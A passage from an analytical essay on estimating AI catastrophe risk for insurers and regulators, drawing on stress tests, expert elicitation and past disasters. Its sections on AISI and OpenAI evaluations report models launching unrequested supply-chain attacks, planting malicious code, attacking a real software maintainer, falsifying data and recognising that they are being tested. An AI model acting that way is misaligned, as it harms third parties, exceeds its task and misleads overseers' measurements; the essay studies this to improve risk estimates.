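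The CrowdStrike outage seems a better guide than NotPetya to an accidental AI failure, because a trusted supplier sent the same fault to all its customers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand. A faulty AI model could be easier to replace, since a developer can switch its customers back to an older version. It could also be harder to notice, because a model can make subtle mistakes without crashing. NotPetya is closer to an attack in which AI agents spread from one firm to another.

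Costs can also rise when many firms need help at once. Clark and colleagues describe how builders and materials become scarce after a large disaster, so repairs can cost more than the buildings were worth beforehand. Specialists who restore computer systems would probably be just as scarce after a widespread AI failure. A damage function based on isolated incidents would then underestimate the losses.

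An insurer can look for accumulation, where one event causes many losses, without knowing how often failures happen. Clark and colleagues describe a method for natural disasters that applies an event of a chosen rarity to each location in turn and compares the losses. For AI, an insurer could apply the same failure to each major model. If an insurer had 10,000 customers using the same model, and a failure of that model cost it $50,000 per customer, it would lose $500 million.

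| AI model | Customers | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | $300 million |
| B | 3,000 | $150 million |
| C | 1,000 | $50 million |

If each model fails equally often, spreading customers evenly among the three would leave the expected loss unchanged but reduce the largest loss to about $167 million. The largest loss falls only if the models don't share a cloud provider or another point of failure. The insurer also has to know which model each customer depends on, and customers may not know which one their software suppliers use.

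### How insurers respond

When insurers can't estimate a risk, they can limit how much of it they cover. Clark and colleagues say insurers commonly use exclusions, higher deductibles and lower limits on particular kinds of loss where disasters could cause many claims. Many insurers have likewise filed to exclude AI, and others cover it with small limits.

A policy limit caps the insurer's loss from a failure even if the failure rate is unknown. If 6,000 policies depend on one model and each covers up to $1 million of AI losses, a single failure can cost the insurer at most $6 billion. Reducing the limit to $100,000 reduces the maximum to $600 million. The customers then bear the rest of the loss, so society is no safer unless this makes them more careful.

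An insurer that enters zero for excluded AI losses in its financial module assumes that courts will read the exclusion's wording as it does. After the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers refused to pay a $1.4 billion claim by the drug company Merck because their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts ruled against them, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Courts may find it especially hard to decide whether AI caused a loss when an employee used it for only part of a task.

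AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, published a report in July 2026 that estimated the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at roughly $100 billion. AIUC has a commercial interest in persuading companies that the risk is large enough to need insurance, but the amount isn't absurd, since Henderson and colleagues' extrapolation for cyber events reaches a similar size. A premium also depends on how often such a loss happens. A $100 billion loss adds $5 billion a year to expected losses if it happens once in 20 years, and $500 million if it happens once in 200.

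Insurers that buy catastrophe models often have an incentive to prefer low estimates. European rules tie an insurer's capital to its 1-in-200 year loss, so an insurer with a lower estimate can hold less capital and buy less reinsurance. Suppose five vendors honestly build models whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low, with independent errors. If the insurer buys the model with the lowest estimate, that estimate has a 97% chance of being too low. Vendors who notice that low estimates sell may also lower their own.

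Competition may leave the most optimistic insurers with the largest share of the losses, because an insurer that underestimates a risk charges less for it and attracts more customers. Clark and colleagues point out that vendors keep many of their models' assumptions secret, which makes it hard for insurers to tell why two estimates differ. They expect more open models, which would let insurers and regulators test how much each assumption matters.

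AI developers have similar freedom to choose a favourable method. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. A regulator could require developers to commit to a method before they see its result, or to report the results of several models. Those models might give different estimates of the total harm but still show the same safeguard reducing it most, which could be enough to decide what a developer should fix first.

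## Using stress tests and scenarios as evidence

Catastrophe models of AI are weakest at estimating how often severe failures begin. Analysts who lack a record of such failures often turn to stress tests, which measure how a system behaves under conditions the testers choose. They also use scenarios, which describe a possible disaster in enough detail to estimate its cost. Both can improve a model, but people easily mistake a result under chosen conditions for a prediction about ordinary use.

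### What the UK's test of GPT-6 Astra measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. In 29.2% of runs, the model launched a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, trying to plant malicious code in open-source software to reach its target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, both older models. The article describes the attacks as completed, but AISI's own report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), counts every attempt to deliver the code, including those that the software's maintainer blocked.

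The test conditions were unusual. Each run gave the model a difficult hacking exercise, notes on a long series of failed attempts, and what looked like accidental access to the internet. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. A language model wrote 100 scenarios from instructions describing situations likely to elicit the behaviour. Other language models simulated every server and website, so no real system was at risk. In the ten scenarios that elicited the behaviour most often from Astra, it asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, whereas a human supervisor could have said no.

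If C stands for these conditions, the overall probability of an attack in a session is:

P(attack) = P(C) × P(attack | C) + P(not C) × P(attack | not C)

AISI measured only P(attack | C). The table shows what the first product would be for two values of P(C), both invented for illustration.

| Invented frequency of the conditions | Attacks under those conditions | With a million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
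| 1 in 10,000 sessions | 1 in 34,000 sessions | 29 a day |
| 1 in 10 million sessions | 1 in 34 million sessions | One every 34 days |

The two rates differ a thousandfold, although the test result is the same. More runs wouldn't help much, because the 29.2% is already much less uncertain than P(C). With about 500 runs, its 95% interval is roughly 25% to 33%, or 20% to 38% if all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result.

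The test doesn't cover sessions outside its conditions either. Suppose the conditions arise once in ten million sessions, and the model attacks in one of every million other sessions. Those other sessions would then account for 97% of all attacks, and a developer who worked only on the test's conditions would miss them.

### Measuring how often the conditions arise

Developers can estimate P(C) from their logs before any attack has happened, because the conditions are usually far more common than the failure. They could count the sessions in which an agent has failed repeatedly, can reach the internet and has no human supervisor. They can then test the model separately under each set of conditions and add up the results. The database firm might get these figures:

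| Conditions | Share of sessions | Deletion rate in tests | Deletions per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 98.99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Repeated failures | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Repeated failures and an administrator's password | 0.01% | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | | 12 |

The rarest conditions account for 10 of the 12 deletions. If they arose in only one session in a million, they would add 0.1 deletions and the total would fall to about two. This calculation serves the same purpose as the weights in importance sampling. Like importance sampling, a stress test makes failures more common, but without weights we can't convert its result back to the original rate.

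It is difficult to decide which conditions matter. Souly and colleagues added one line to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." In the ten most provocative scenarios, this reduced attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. In an earlier version of the test, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), making the scope explicit reduced attacks from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. A log search that did not account for how users define the scope of a task would therefore combine sessions with very different risks.

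The extra line should cut the attacks caused by the conditions in the ten scenarios by about 84%, however often those conditions arise, so this estimate is useful even without P(C). The same reasoning can show which of several safeguards is worth adding first, provided that the safeguards don't change how often the conditions arise.

### When two tests rank the models differently

Astra attacked almost five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, but it looks safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra had 34 flags (0.063%) and Sol had 73 (0.135%). OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable server outside the assigned target. Sol attacked that server in 55.4% of runs and Astra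 never did.

These tests measure different events, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that neither model is safer under all conditions. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on the planted server is weak evidence about other tasks. To predict which model would cause fewer problems, a buyer would have to know which test conditions are closest to its own use.

A low conditional rate can also reflect a lack of skill. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the supply-chain test on eight models. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.5 in none. When they did not try, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers in their reasoning, while Astra mostly cited scope or harm. The rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 might therefore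 rise if fake accounts became easier to create.

A stress test also isn't always a worst case. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate under those conditions above 78% with 95% confidence. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the model more access than AISI intended. The model also had a limited budget and no human help, which made the task harder. The result could therefore overstate or understate the danger to a real company, depending on the company's defences and the attacker.

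### Combining scenarios with loss data

Banks have long combined expert scenarios with records of their operational losses. In the 2000s the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, began to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against these losses. The models had to cover a 1-in-1,000-year loss and use scenarios as well as data.

Pavel Shevchenko and Mario Wüthrich (2006) proposed treating an expert's opinion as a Bayesian prior. In one of their examples, an expert expects 0.5 losses a year and is two-thirds sure that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. The gamma distribution that fits both statements has a ≈ 3.4 and b ≈ 6.8, so the opinion counts as much as a record of 3.4 losses in 6.8 years.

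An overconfident expert's opinion therefore gets too much weight. If the expert had given a range of 0.4 to 0.6 with the same confidence, the opinion would count as much as about 47 years of data. After four years without a loss, the estimate would fall to 0.32 losses a year with the wider range, but only to 0.46 with the narrower one. A bank that accepts the narrower range needs a good reason to believe that the expert knows as much as 47 years of records would show.

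Kabir Dutta and David Babbel fit a severity distribution to a bank's own losses, then compare it with each scenario. Suppose the fitted distribution implies a $50 million loss once in 200 years, but the experts who wrote the scenario expect one every 20 years. Analysts add losses of that size to the record until they are as frequent as in the scenario, then fit the distribution again. A reviewer can see that the experts consider such a loss ten times as likely as the data suggest, and ask them why.

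The Basel Committee proposed abandoning banks' internal models for operational risk in 2016 and confirmed the decision in 2017. The committee objected that the models were too complex and that banks' methods varied so much that their results couldn't be compared. The replacement is a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and its average losses over ten years. Such a formula is harder to manipulate, but it responds slowly when a bank takes on a new kind of risk.

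This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because banks had far more losses to work with. If a regulator let AI developers choose their own scenarios and weights, the results would probably be just as hard to compare. Setting common scenarios would help, although developers could still disagree about how likely each one is.

### Weighting experts by their record

Researchers can test experts before relying on them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the most widely used method for this, known as the *classical model*. Experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each unknown quantity. They do the same for a set of *seed questions*, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't. The weight of each expert is then:

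weight ∝ calibration score × information score

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, so an expert can't gain influence just by giving narrow ranges. The table shows the calibration scores of three experts after 20 seed questions, assuming their errors fall equally on both sides.

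| Answers inside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

If all three gave equally informative ranges, the expert whose ranges contained 18 answers would get about ten times the weight of the one with 14, and the one with 10 would get almost no weight.

Weights that work on the seed questions might not work on others. To check this, researchers calculate the weights from some seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen (2008) found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested more combinations of questions in 33 later studies, and performance weights did better in 26. This is good evidence that performance weights help with moderate quantities in the experts' own fields. It is weaker evidence for rare catastrophes,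 because a few dozen questions about 5% and 95% limits can't show whether an expert's one-in-10,000 estimates are right.

AI offers plenty of seed questions, since new test results appear every month. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to crack Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. One wrong forecast doesn't show that the forecasters are badly calibrated, but twenty with stated ranges would be informative. But forecasting test scores is a different skill from forecasting harm. Jackson and colleagues note that few methods exist for putting probabilities on catastrophic AI scenarios, and that most work on these scenarios remains qualitative.

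Language models are a cheap alternative to human experts. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. However, the models' forecasts leaned towards "yes", and the questions would be settled within months. The simulated experts in the ransomware model predicted much smaller effects of AI than the human experts did, and we don't yet have outcomes to show which group was closer.

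Asking one model to play five experts adds less information than asking five people. If the correlation between the simulated experts' errors were 0.8, for example, the five would count as only 1.2 independent experts under the earlier formula for effective sample size. Analysts can easily put thousands of seed questions to a language model, but the answers must have emerged after the model's training, or the model may have memorized them.

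### Pricing one disaster a year

US insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run an annual *data call*, in which it asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack described in detail.

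Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the latest scenario. Terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. Each insurer calculates its losses and how much of them it and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers have to take part, and over 90% of those eligible respond. The Treasury receives the results as anonymous totals. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the losses came to more than $240 billion.

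Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. They argue that war games produce stories about AI disasters but rarely estimate the total cost, and that insurers have the staff and computing power to do so. They estimate that the terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version could also show how losses accumulate across the industry, since an insurer can see how much its own customers depend on a cloud provider or AI model but can't see the losses at hundreds of other insurers.

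The insurers' answers to the data call give the size of losses but don't show whether a $240 billion loss would happen once a century or once in 10,000 years. A catastrophe model could use the answers for its damage functions and financial terms, but its event rates would have to come from somewhere else.

The insurers estimate the loss on the assumption that the attack has happened, so an absurd scenario could produce as large a figure as a realistic one. This weakens one of the proposal's arguments, because Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting discipline to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The exercise would calm fears only if the estimated losses turned out to be small.

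Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that AI disasters could be much larger than a terrorist attack and set off further disasters. They reply that insurers already know how to price many of the consequences, such as a cloud outage or the release of a biological weapon, whether or not AI was the cause. Their argument is persuasive for damage that resembles past disasters. For AI, though, the Treasury would have to ask about losses that policies exclude, because insurers that had excluded AI could truthfully report no loss from an event that ruined their customers.

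### Vivid scenarios and missing ones

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any event that fit the second description would also fit the first. People could overestimate the probability of the Treasury's combination of a hijacked plane and a cyberattack for the same reason. If the plane attack had a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and the cyberattack accompanied it one time in ten, the probability of both would be 1 in 10,000 a year.

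Analysts can keep a scenario's detail, which insurers need for pricing, but estimate the probability of a broader class of events. For the Treasury's scenario, that class might be any event that destroys several data centres and disables a cloud provider in the same week. Analysts can also choose scenarios by working through a list of systems and possible harms instead of asking which disasters come to mind.

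A list of failure scenarios is always incomplete, so adding up their risks gives at best a lower bound on the total, and people tend to underestimate how much is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, the share that people assigned to "other" rose from about 8% to 14%, but it should have risen to about 47%.

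Jackson and colleagues point to the structured search of Wisakanto and colleagues as an alternative to picking well-known attacks. Analysts can also use past incidents to estimate how much a list of scenarios misses. If three of last year's ten severe incidents matched nothing on the list drawn up beforehand, the list covered about 70% of incidents, and dividing its predicted rate by 0.7 gives a rough correction. The correction would be unreliable with so few incidents, and it wouldn't account for kinds of catastrophe that have never occurred. AISI based its supply-chain test on known incidents and considers finding new kinds of failure an urgent open problem, Help Net Security reports.

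### Shared errors and models fitted to a scenario

Agreement among experts may only mean that they have read the same reports, in which case adding more experts barely helps. Cooke's weights can't correct an error that every expert makes. Analysts can reduce this risk by choosing experts from different fields and collecting their estimates before they talk to one another. They can also ask experts for their reasons and check whether estimates that seem independent rest on the same assumption. If so, varying that assumption in the model gives a range that reflects the uncertainty better than averaging the answers does.

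Fitting a model to a scenario can create a different kind of false agreement. Suppose the insurer of AI agents has a scenario that puts its 100-year loss at $131 million. It expects a loss above $10 million every two years, as before, and adjusts the scale of the severity distribution until the model gives the right answer. Three different tail shapes can all match the scenario:

| Tail shape (ξ) | Scale, in $ millions | 100-year loss, in $ millions | 1,000-year loss, in $ millions |
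|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20.5 | 131 | 262 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 131 | 437 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 131 | 805 |

The match shows only that the insurer adjusted the scale correctly. It gives no support to any of the three estimates of the 1,000-year loss. Some fitting is unavoidable when there are few losses, but the insurer can fit the model without one scenario, then compare the model's predicted loss for that scenario with the experts' estimate. The insurer should also report every tail shape that fits.

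### Models that recognise the test

In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI models can also behave differently in tests, which biases the measured failure rate. A model may attack because it identifies its surroundings as simulated and predicts no real harm, which makes the rate too high. The rate will be too low if the model behaves better than usual because it identifies that its alignment is being tested.

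Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Its overall attack rate of 32% therefore puts no limit on its attack rate in the other 11% of runs, where it could have attacked every time or never. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in fewer than 10% of runs, and it attacked in 60% of all runs, so its attack rate in the runs without such statements must have been between 56% and 67%. This doesn't rule out bias, because Mythos 5 also sometimes described websites as simulated, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences it.

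The opposite bias makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but Anthropic's recent models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before its release, similarly considered the model's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but across Apollo's tests it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting.

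Developers can compare results with and without the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks where either model mentioned one, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. The tasks that arouse suspicion may also differ from the others in ways that affect the failure rate.

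A more direct check is to change the information the model is given. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated a real incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked a software maintainer while claiming that he was simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that this would harm someone. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A belief that the target was simulated doesn't seem to explain all of this behaviour.

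A model can also be wrong to believe that its target is simulated. Souly and colleagues describe a case where Astra suspected that a 64-character code was fake because it had counted only 63 characters. If a model attacks whenever it thinks its target is simulated, the risk in real use depends on how often it mistakes a real target for a simulated one. A stress test that provokes the belief can estimate the chance of an attack given the mistake, but developers would have to search real logs to find how often the mistake occurs. The mistake does occur outside simulations. AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of the July exercise that led to its investigation.

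## Updating the estimate after a single extreme event

After a severe failure, analysts have to decide how much to raise their estimate of how often such failures occur. The size of the increase depends mainly on how much evidence supported the old estimate and whether the event was plausible under the old model. The event also distorts the analysis because it usually determines when the analysis is done and leads people to change the system.

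### How far one event should move the rate

Suppose analysts start from a gamma prior, in which a acts as a number of earlier events and b as the exposure that produced them. After a further exposure of t, the mean rate is a / (b + t) if nothing has happened and (a + 1) / (b + t) if one event has. The event therefore multiplies the estimate by:

update factor = (a + 1) / a

| a | Update factor |
|---|---|
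| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1.02 |

Two analysts who agree on a failure rate can still revise it very differently after the same event. Suppose both expect a failure once in 1,000 years, but one uses a gamma prior with a = 0.5 and b = 500, while the other uses a = 5 and b = 5,000. If the failure happens the next year, the first analyst's estimate rises to once in 334 years and the second's only to once in 834. The second analyst's prior is equivalent to having seen five events in 5,000 years, and the analyst should be able to say what evidence supports it.

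Before any failure occurs, a reviewer can test an estimate by asking how much a single event would change it. Someone who answers "by a fifth" is claiming to have evidence equivalent to five past events. For a kind of AI failure that has never happened, that claim would need strong support from similar systems.

### A wrong rate or a wrong model

The update factor assumes that the model is right and only its rate is uncertain. To allow for a wrong model, analysts can write down a rival in advance and give it a small probability. After an event, Bayes' theorem gives:

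new odds on the rival = old odds × P(event | rival) / P(event | main model)

The database firm's fault tree predicted 0.002 permanent losses a year if its safeguards fail independently, and 0.10 if half of each safeguard's failure probability comes from a shared cause. Suppose the engineers assign a 5% probability to the shared-cause model. Weighting the two predictions by their probabilities gives one loss in about 145 years. A loss in the first year is 50 times as likely under the shared-cause model, so observing one raises that model's probability to 72% and the combined estimate to one loss in 14 years.

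If the engineers had considered only the independent model, with a = 5, the same loss would have raised their estimate from 0.002 to 0.0024 per year. They would have attributed the loss to bad luck and kept using the fault tree.

Years without a loss count in favour of the main model. If the loss had come after ten clean years, the rival's probability would have fallen to 2% before the loss and risen to about 50% after it. A rival model proposed after the event needs support from other evidence, because analysts can always construct a model that makes the event look likely.

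### The Venezuelan rainfall of 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport on Venezuela's coast, almost three times the previous daily record. The disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people (Coles and Pericchi, 2003, *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*). Earlier analysts had fitted a Gumbel distribution, which assumes a tail shape of zero, to the largest daily rainfall of each year.

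*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) includes a table of the return periods that different models give for this event. All the models in the table use only data from before the event.

| Model | Return period in years |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, best fit | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, averaged over plausible parameters | 2,170,000 |
| Tail shape estimated, best fit | 4,280 |
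| Tail shape estimated, averaged over plausible parameters | 660 |
| The same, using daily data | 260 |
| The same, with separate wet and dry seasons | 130 |

Estimating the tail shape from the data shortens the return period by far the most. Averaging over plausible parameters also shortens it, because some of them imply a much heavier tail than the best fit does. Under the last model, the chance of such a day within 50 years was about one in three.

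Adding the storm to the data shortens the two-season model's return period from 130 years to 70, a factor of less than two. The choice between that model and the best-fit Gumbel changes the estimate by a factor of about 135,000. An analyst who had given the two-season model a probability of only one in 10,000, and the Gumbel the rest, should have raised it to about 93% after the storm.

We have no long later record at Maiquetía to test the revised figure. The developers also knew about the disaster when they designed the model, so they may have chosen features that made the event look less surprising. As a check, Sisson and colleagues let the number of seasons vary instead of fixing it at two, and the return period hardly changed.

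The Gumbel model had failed elsewhere too. At Lake Managua in Nicaragua, it gave the inflow from Hurricane Mitch in 1998 a return period of more than 800,000 years, while the most flexible model gave 311 years. Near Ponce in Puerto Rico, analysts had put the 100-year daily rainfall at 12 to 14 inches, but more than 22 inches fell in October 1985. These cases make it less convincing to explain the earlier failure as a freak event, although they attracted attention because disasters had happened there.

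Flexible models can instead overestimate extremes. For San Juan, Puerto Rico, the 1,000-year daily rainfall under one such model was more than 1,400 mm, and hydrologists objected that predictions this large were physically unrealistic. A planner who replaced the Gumbel model with this one might pay for protection against more rain than is physically possible.

### The loss of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

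Suppose that before the first Space Shuttle flight, NASA had given a 99% probability to its managers' estimate that one flight in 100,000 would end in the loss of the shuttle, and 1% to its engineers' estimate of one in 100. After 24 successful flights and a loss on the 25th, the probability of the engineers' estimate would have risen to 89%, and the estimated risk for the next flight would have been about one in 110. Even if the engineers' estimate had started at 0.1%, it would have risen to 44%.

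An analyst who kept the managers' model and adjusted only its rate, with a = 0.5, would have estimated about one in 33,000, which is three times the original figure but still far too low.

The loss of Challenger hardly changed the estimate of anyone who had looked at the history of rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters. One more failure raises that rate by less than 1%. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100. Since each shuttle used two boosters, even one in 100 per booster meant a loss about every 50 flights. At that rate, there was a 40% chance of at least one loss in the first 25.

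A study for NASA just after the Challenger accident put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 78 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The shuttle flew 110 more times, and NASA lost one more orbiter, Columbia, in 2003. At the study's rate, 1.4 losses would be expected over those flights, so the record supports its estimate. At the NASA managers' rate of one in 100,000, the chance of another loss was about 0.1%.

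After 30 years of experience, NASA recalculated the early risk as one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16, according to collectSPACE, a space history site. If these figures are right, the 24 successes before Challenger had only a 7% chance. NASA may have been lucky, or the later analysts may have overestimated the early risk because they knew which parts had failed.

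### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion, then a record. Eleven insurers failed. A 1986 industry study had examined how insurers would cope with two $7 billion hurricanes, but Andrew alone cost them more than the two combined.

The storm itself was less surprising than the bill. Two hurricanes of the highest category, Category 5, had struck the US mainland between 1900 and 1991, and Andrew was the third. It raised the observed rate from one in 46 years to one in 31. (Meteorologists classified Andrew as Category 4 until 2002, so insurers at the time had even less reason to change their estimates of how often such storms arrive.)

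The larger error was in the estimated cost of a strong hurricane. Insurers had relied heavily on past losses, but far more people now lived on Florida's coast, in houses that cost more to rebuild. If a coast has twice as many houses and each costs twice as much to repair, the same storm costs four times as much. Catastrophe models, which many insurers adopted after Hurricane Andrew, avoid this error because they estimate losses for the houses that exist today. Such models were available before Andrew, and one modelling firm estimated the loss at $13 billion within hours of landfall.

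Later storms supported the higher loss estimates. Four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, and Hurricane Katrina cost insurers more than $40 billion in 2005. The next Category 5 landfall on the mainland came in 2018, 26 years after the previous one. That gap fits the revised storm rate but is weak evidence for it.

The new models still had gaps. *Unearthing uncertainty*, by Saleh, reports that modellers revised them after storm surge in Katrina and inland flooding in Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Saleh argues that learning from an event doesn't mean the model failed, and that many apparent errors come from users who enter insured values that are too low. This is partly right, but Saleh works for Moody's, which sells catastrophe models. If a model omits a major cause of loss, its estimates are too low whether or not anyone could have known to include it.

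### Fukushima

In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) compare four ways to update the rate of core meltdowns. They use a record of nine meltdowns from 1959 to 1989 and count the three reactors at Fukushima in 2011 as one event. The table gives the rates per 100,000 reactor-years.

| Model | Before | After | Increase |
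|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 62 | 67 | 8% |
| Constant rate with a gamma prior | 41 | 44 | 8% |
| Rate that changes steadily over time | 1.0 | 3.2 | 230% |
| Recent years weighted most | 4.4 | 195 | 4,300% |

The update factor explains the first two rows. Going from nine events to ten would raise the rate by 11% if exposure stayed the same, but the extra year of operation increased exposure by about 3%, so the rate rises by 8%. The prior in the second row counts as one more event, from a safety study, so the result is similar.

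The last model reduces the weight of all past data by about 19% every year. By 2011 the nine earlier meltdowns counted as 0.02 of an event in total, so any new one would dominate the estimate. The estimate rose tenfold according to the paper's abstract, but its table shows a rise to 44 times the earlier value.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that all years are equally informative. They argue that an accident exposes weaknesses that many plants share, such as outdated assumptions about natural hazards and weak regulators. In a later version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), they report that the independence assumption fails when they include less serious accidents. But reactors have also become safer, which would by itself make recent years more informative than old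 ones. The weighted model in the 2012 paper had no separate term for that trend, so the test can't show that discounting older years so quickly is justified.

No commercial power reactor appears to have had a core meltdown from 2012 through 2025. With about 430 reactors, the constant-rate model predicted about four meltdowns in that time and only a 2% chance of none. The model with a steadily falling rate predicted at most 0.2. This record supports the idea that reactors have become safer, but it can't show whether Fukushima should have tripled the estimated rate. It also doesn't refute the weighted model, which lowers its estimate after every year without a meltdown.

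Fourteen years without a meltdown are also too few to distinguish between other estimates. SciTechDaily reports that after Fukushima, Max Planck researchers predicted a meltdown every 10 to 20 years, 200 times as often as earlier estimates. At those rates, the chance of none in 14 years is between 25% and 50%. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares a rate of one major accident every 25 years for 400 reactors, based on past accidents, with a rate of one every 2,500 years, based on safety studies. Fourteen years without an accident are less than twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

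After the Fukushima accident, two French authors mistook an expected number of accidents for a probability in a simple calculation. They counted four reactor explosions in 14,000 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. They multiplied this rate by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years, got 1.22 expected accidents, and called an accident in Europe a certainty. At that rate, the probability of at least one accident is 71%, or 46% if Fukushima counts as one event.

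### Stopping the clock at the event

People often commission a study because a disaster has just happened. If they divide one event by the time that had passed until it occurred, the result is too high on average. For an event with probability p each year, Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, derive the average of one divided by the waiting time:

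average estimate = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If the true rate is 1% a year, the average estimate is 4.7%. An event in the second year gives an estimate of 50%, and the lower estimates from long waits can't fully offset such overestimates.

Estimates of the size of extreme events have a similar bias. Barlow and colleagues show that when analysts stop at the first event above a fixed threshold, including that event makes estimated return levels too high on average, and leaving it out makes them too low. If the tail is exponential and the threshold is the 100-year level, their formulas give an average error of +17% with the event and −5% without it. Although leaving the event out gives a smaller average error in this case, it discards the most informative observation about the tail, and in simulations the resulting 95% intervals often missed the true value.

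In December 2015 the River Lune in northern England reached the highest flow ever measured in the UK. The flood's estimated return period was about 2,561 years based on the earlier data, and fell to 188 years when Barlow and colleagues included the flood. The estimated tail shape moved from −0.07, which implies a maximum possible flood, to 0.04, which implies no upper limit.

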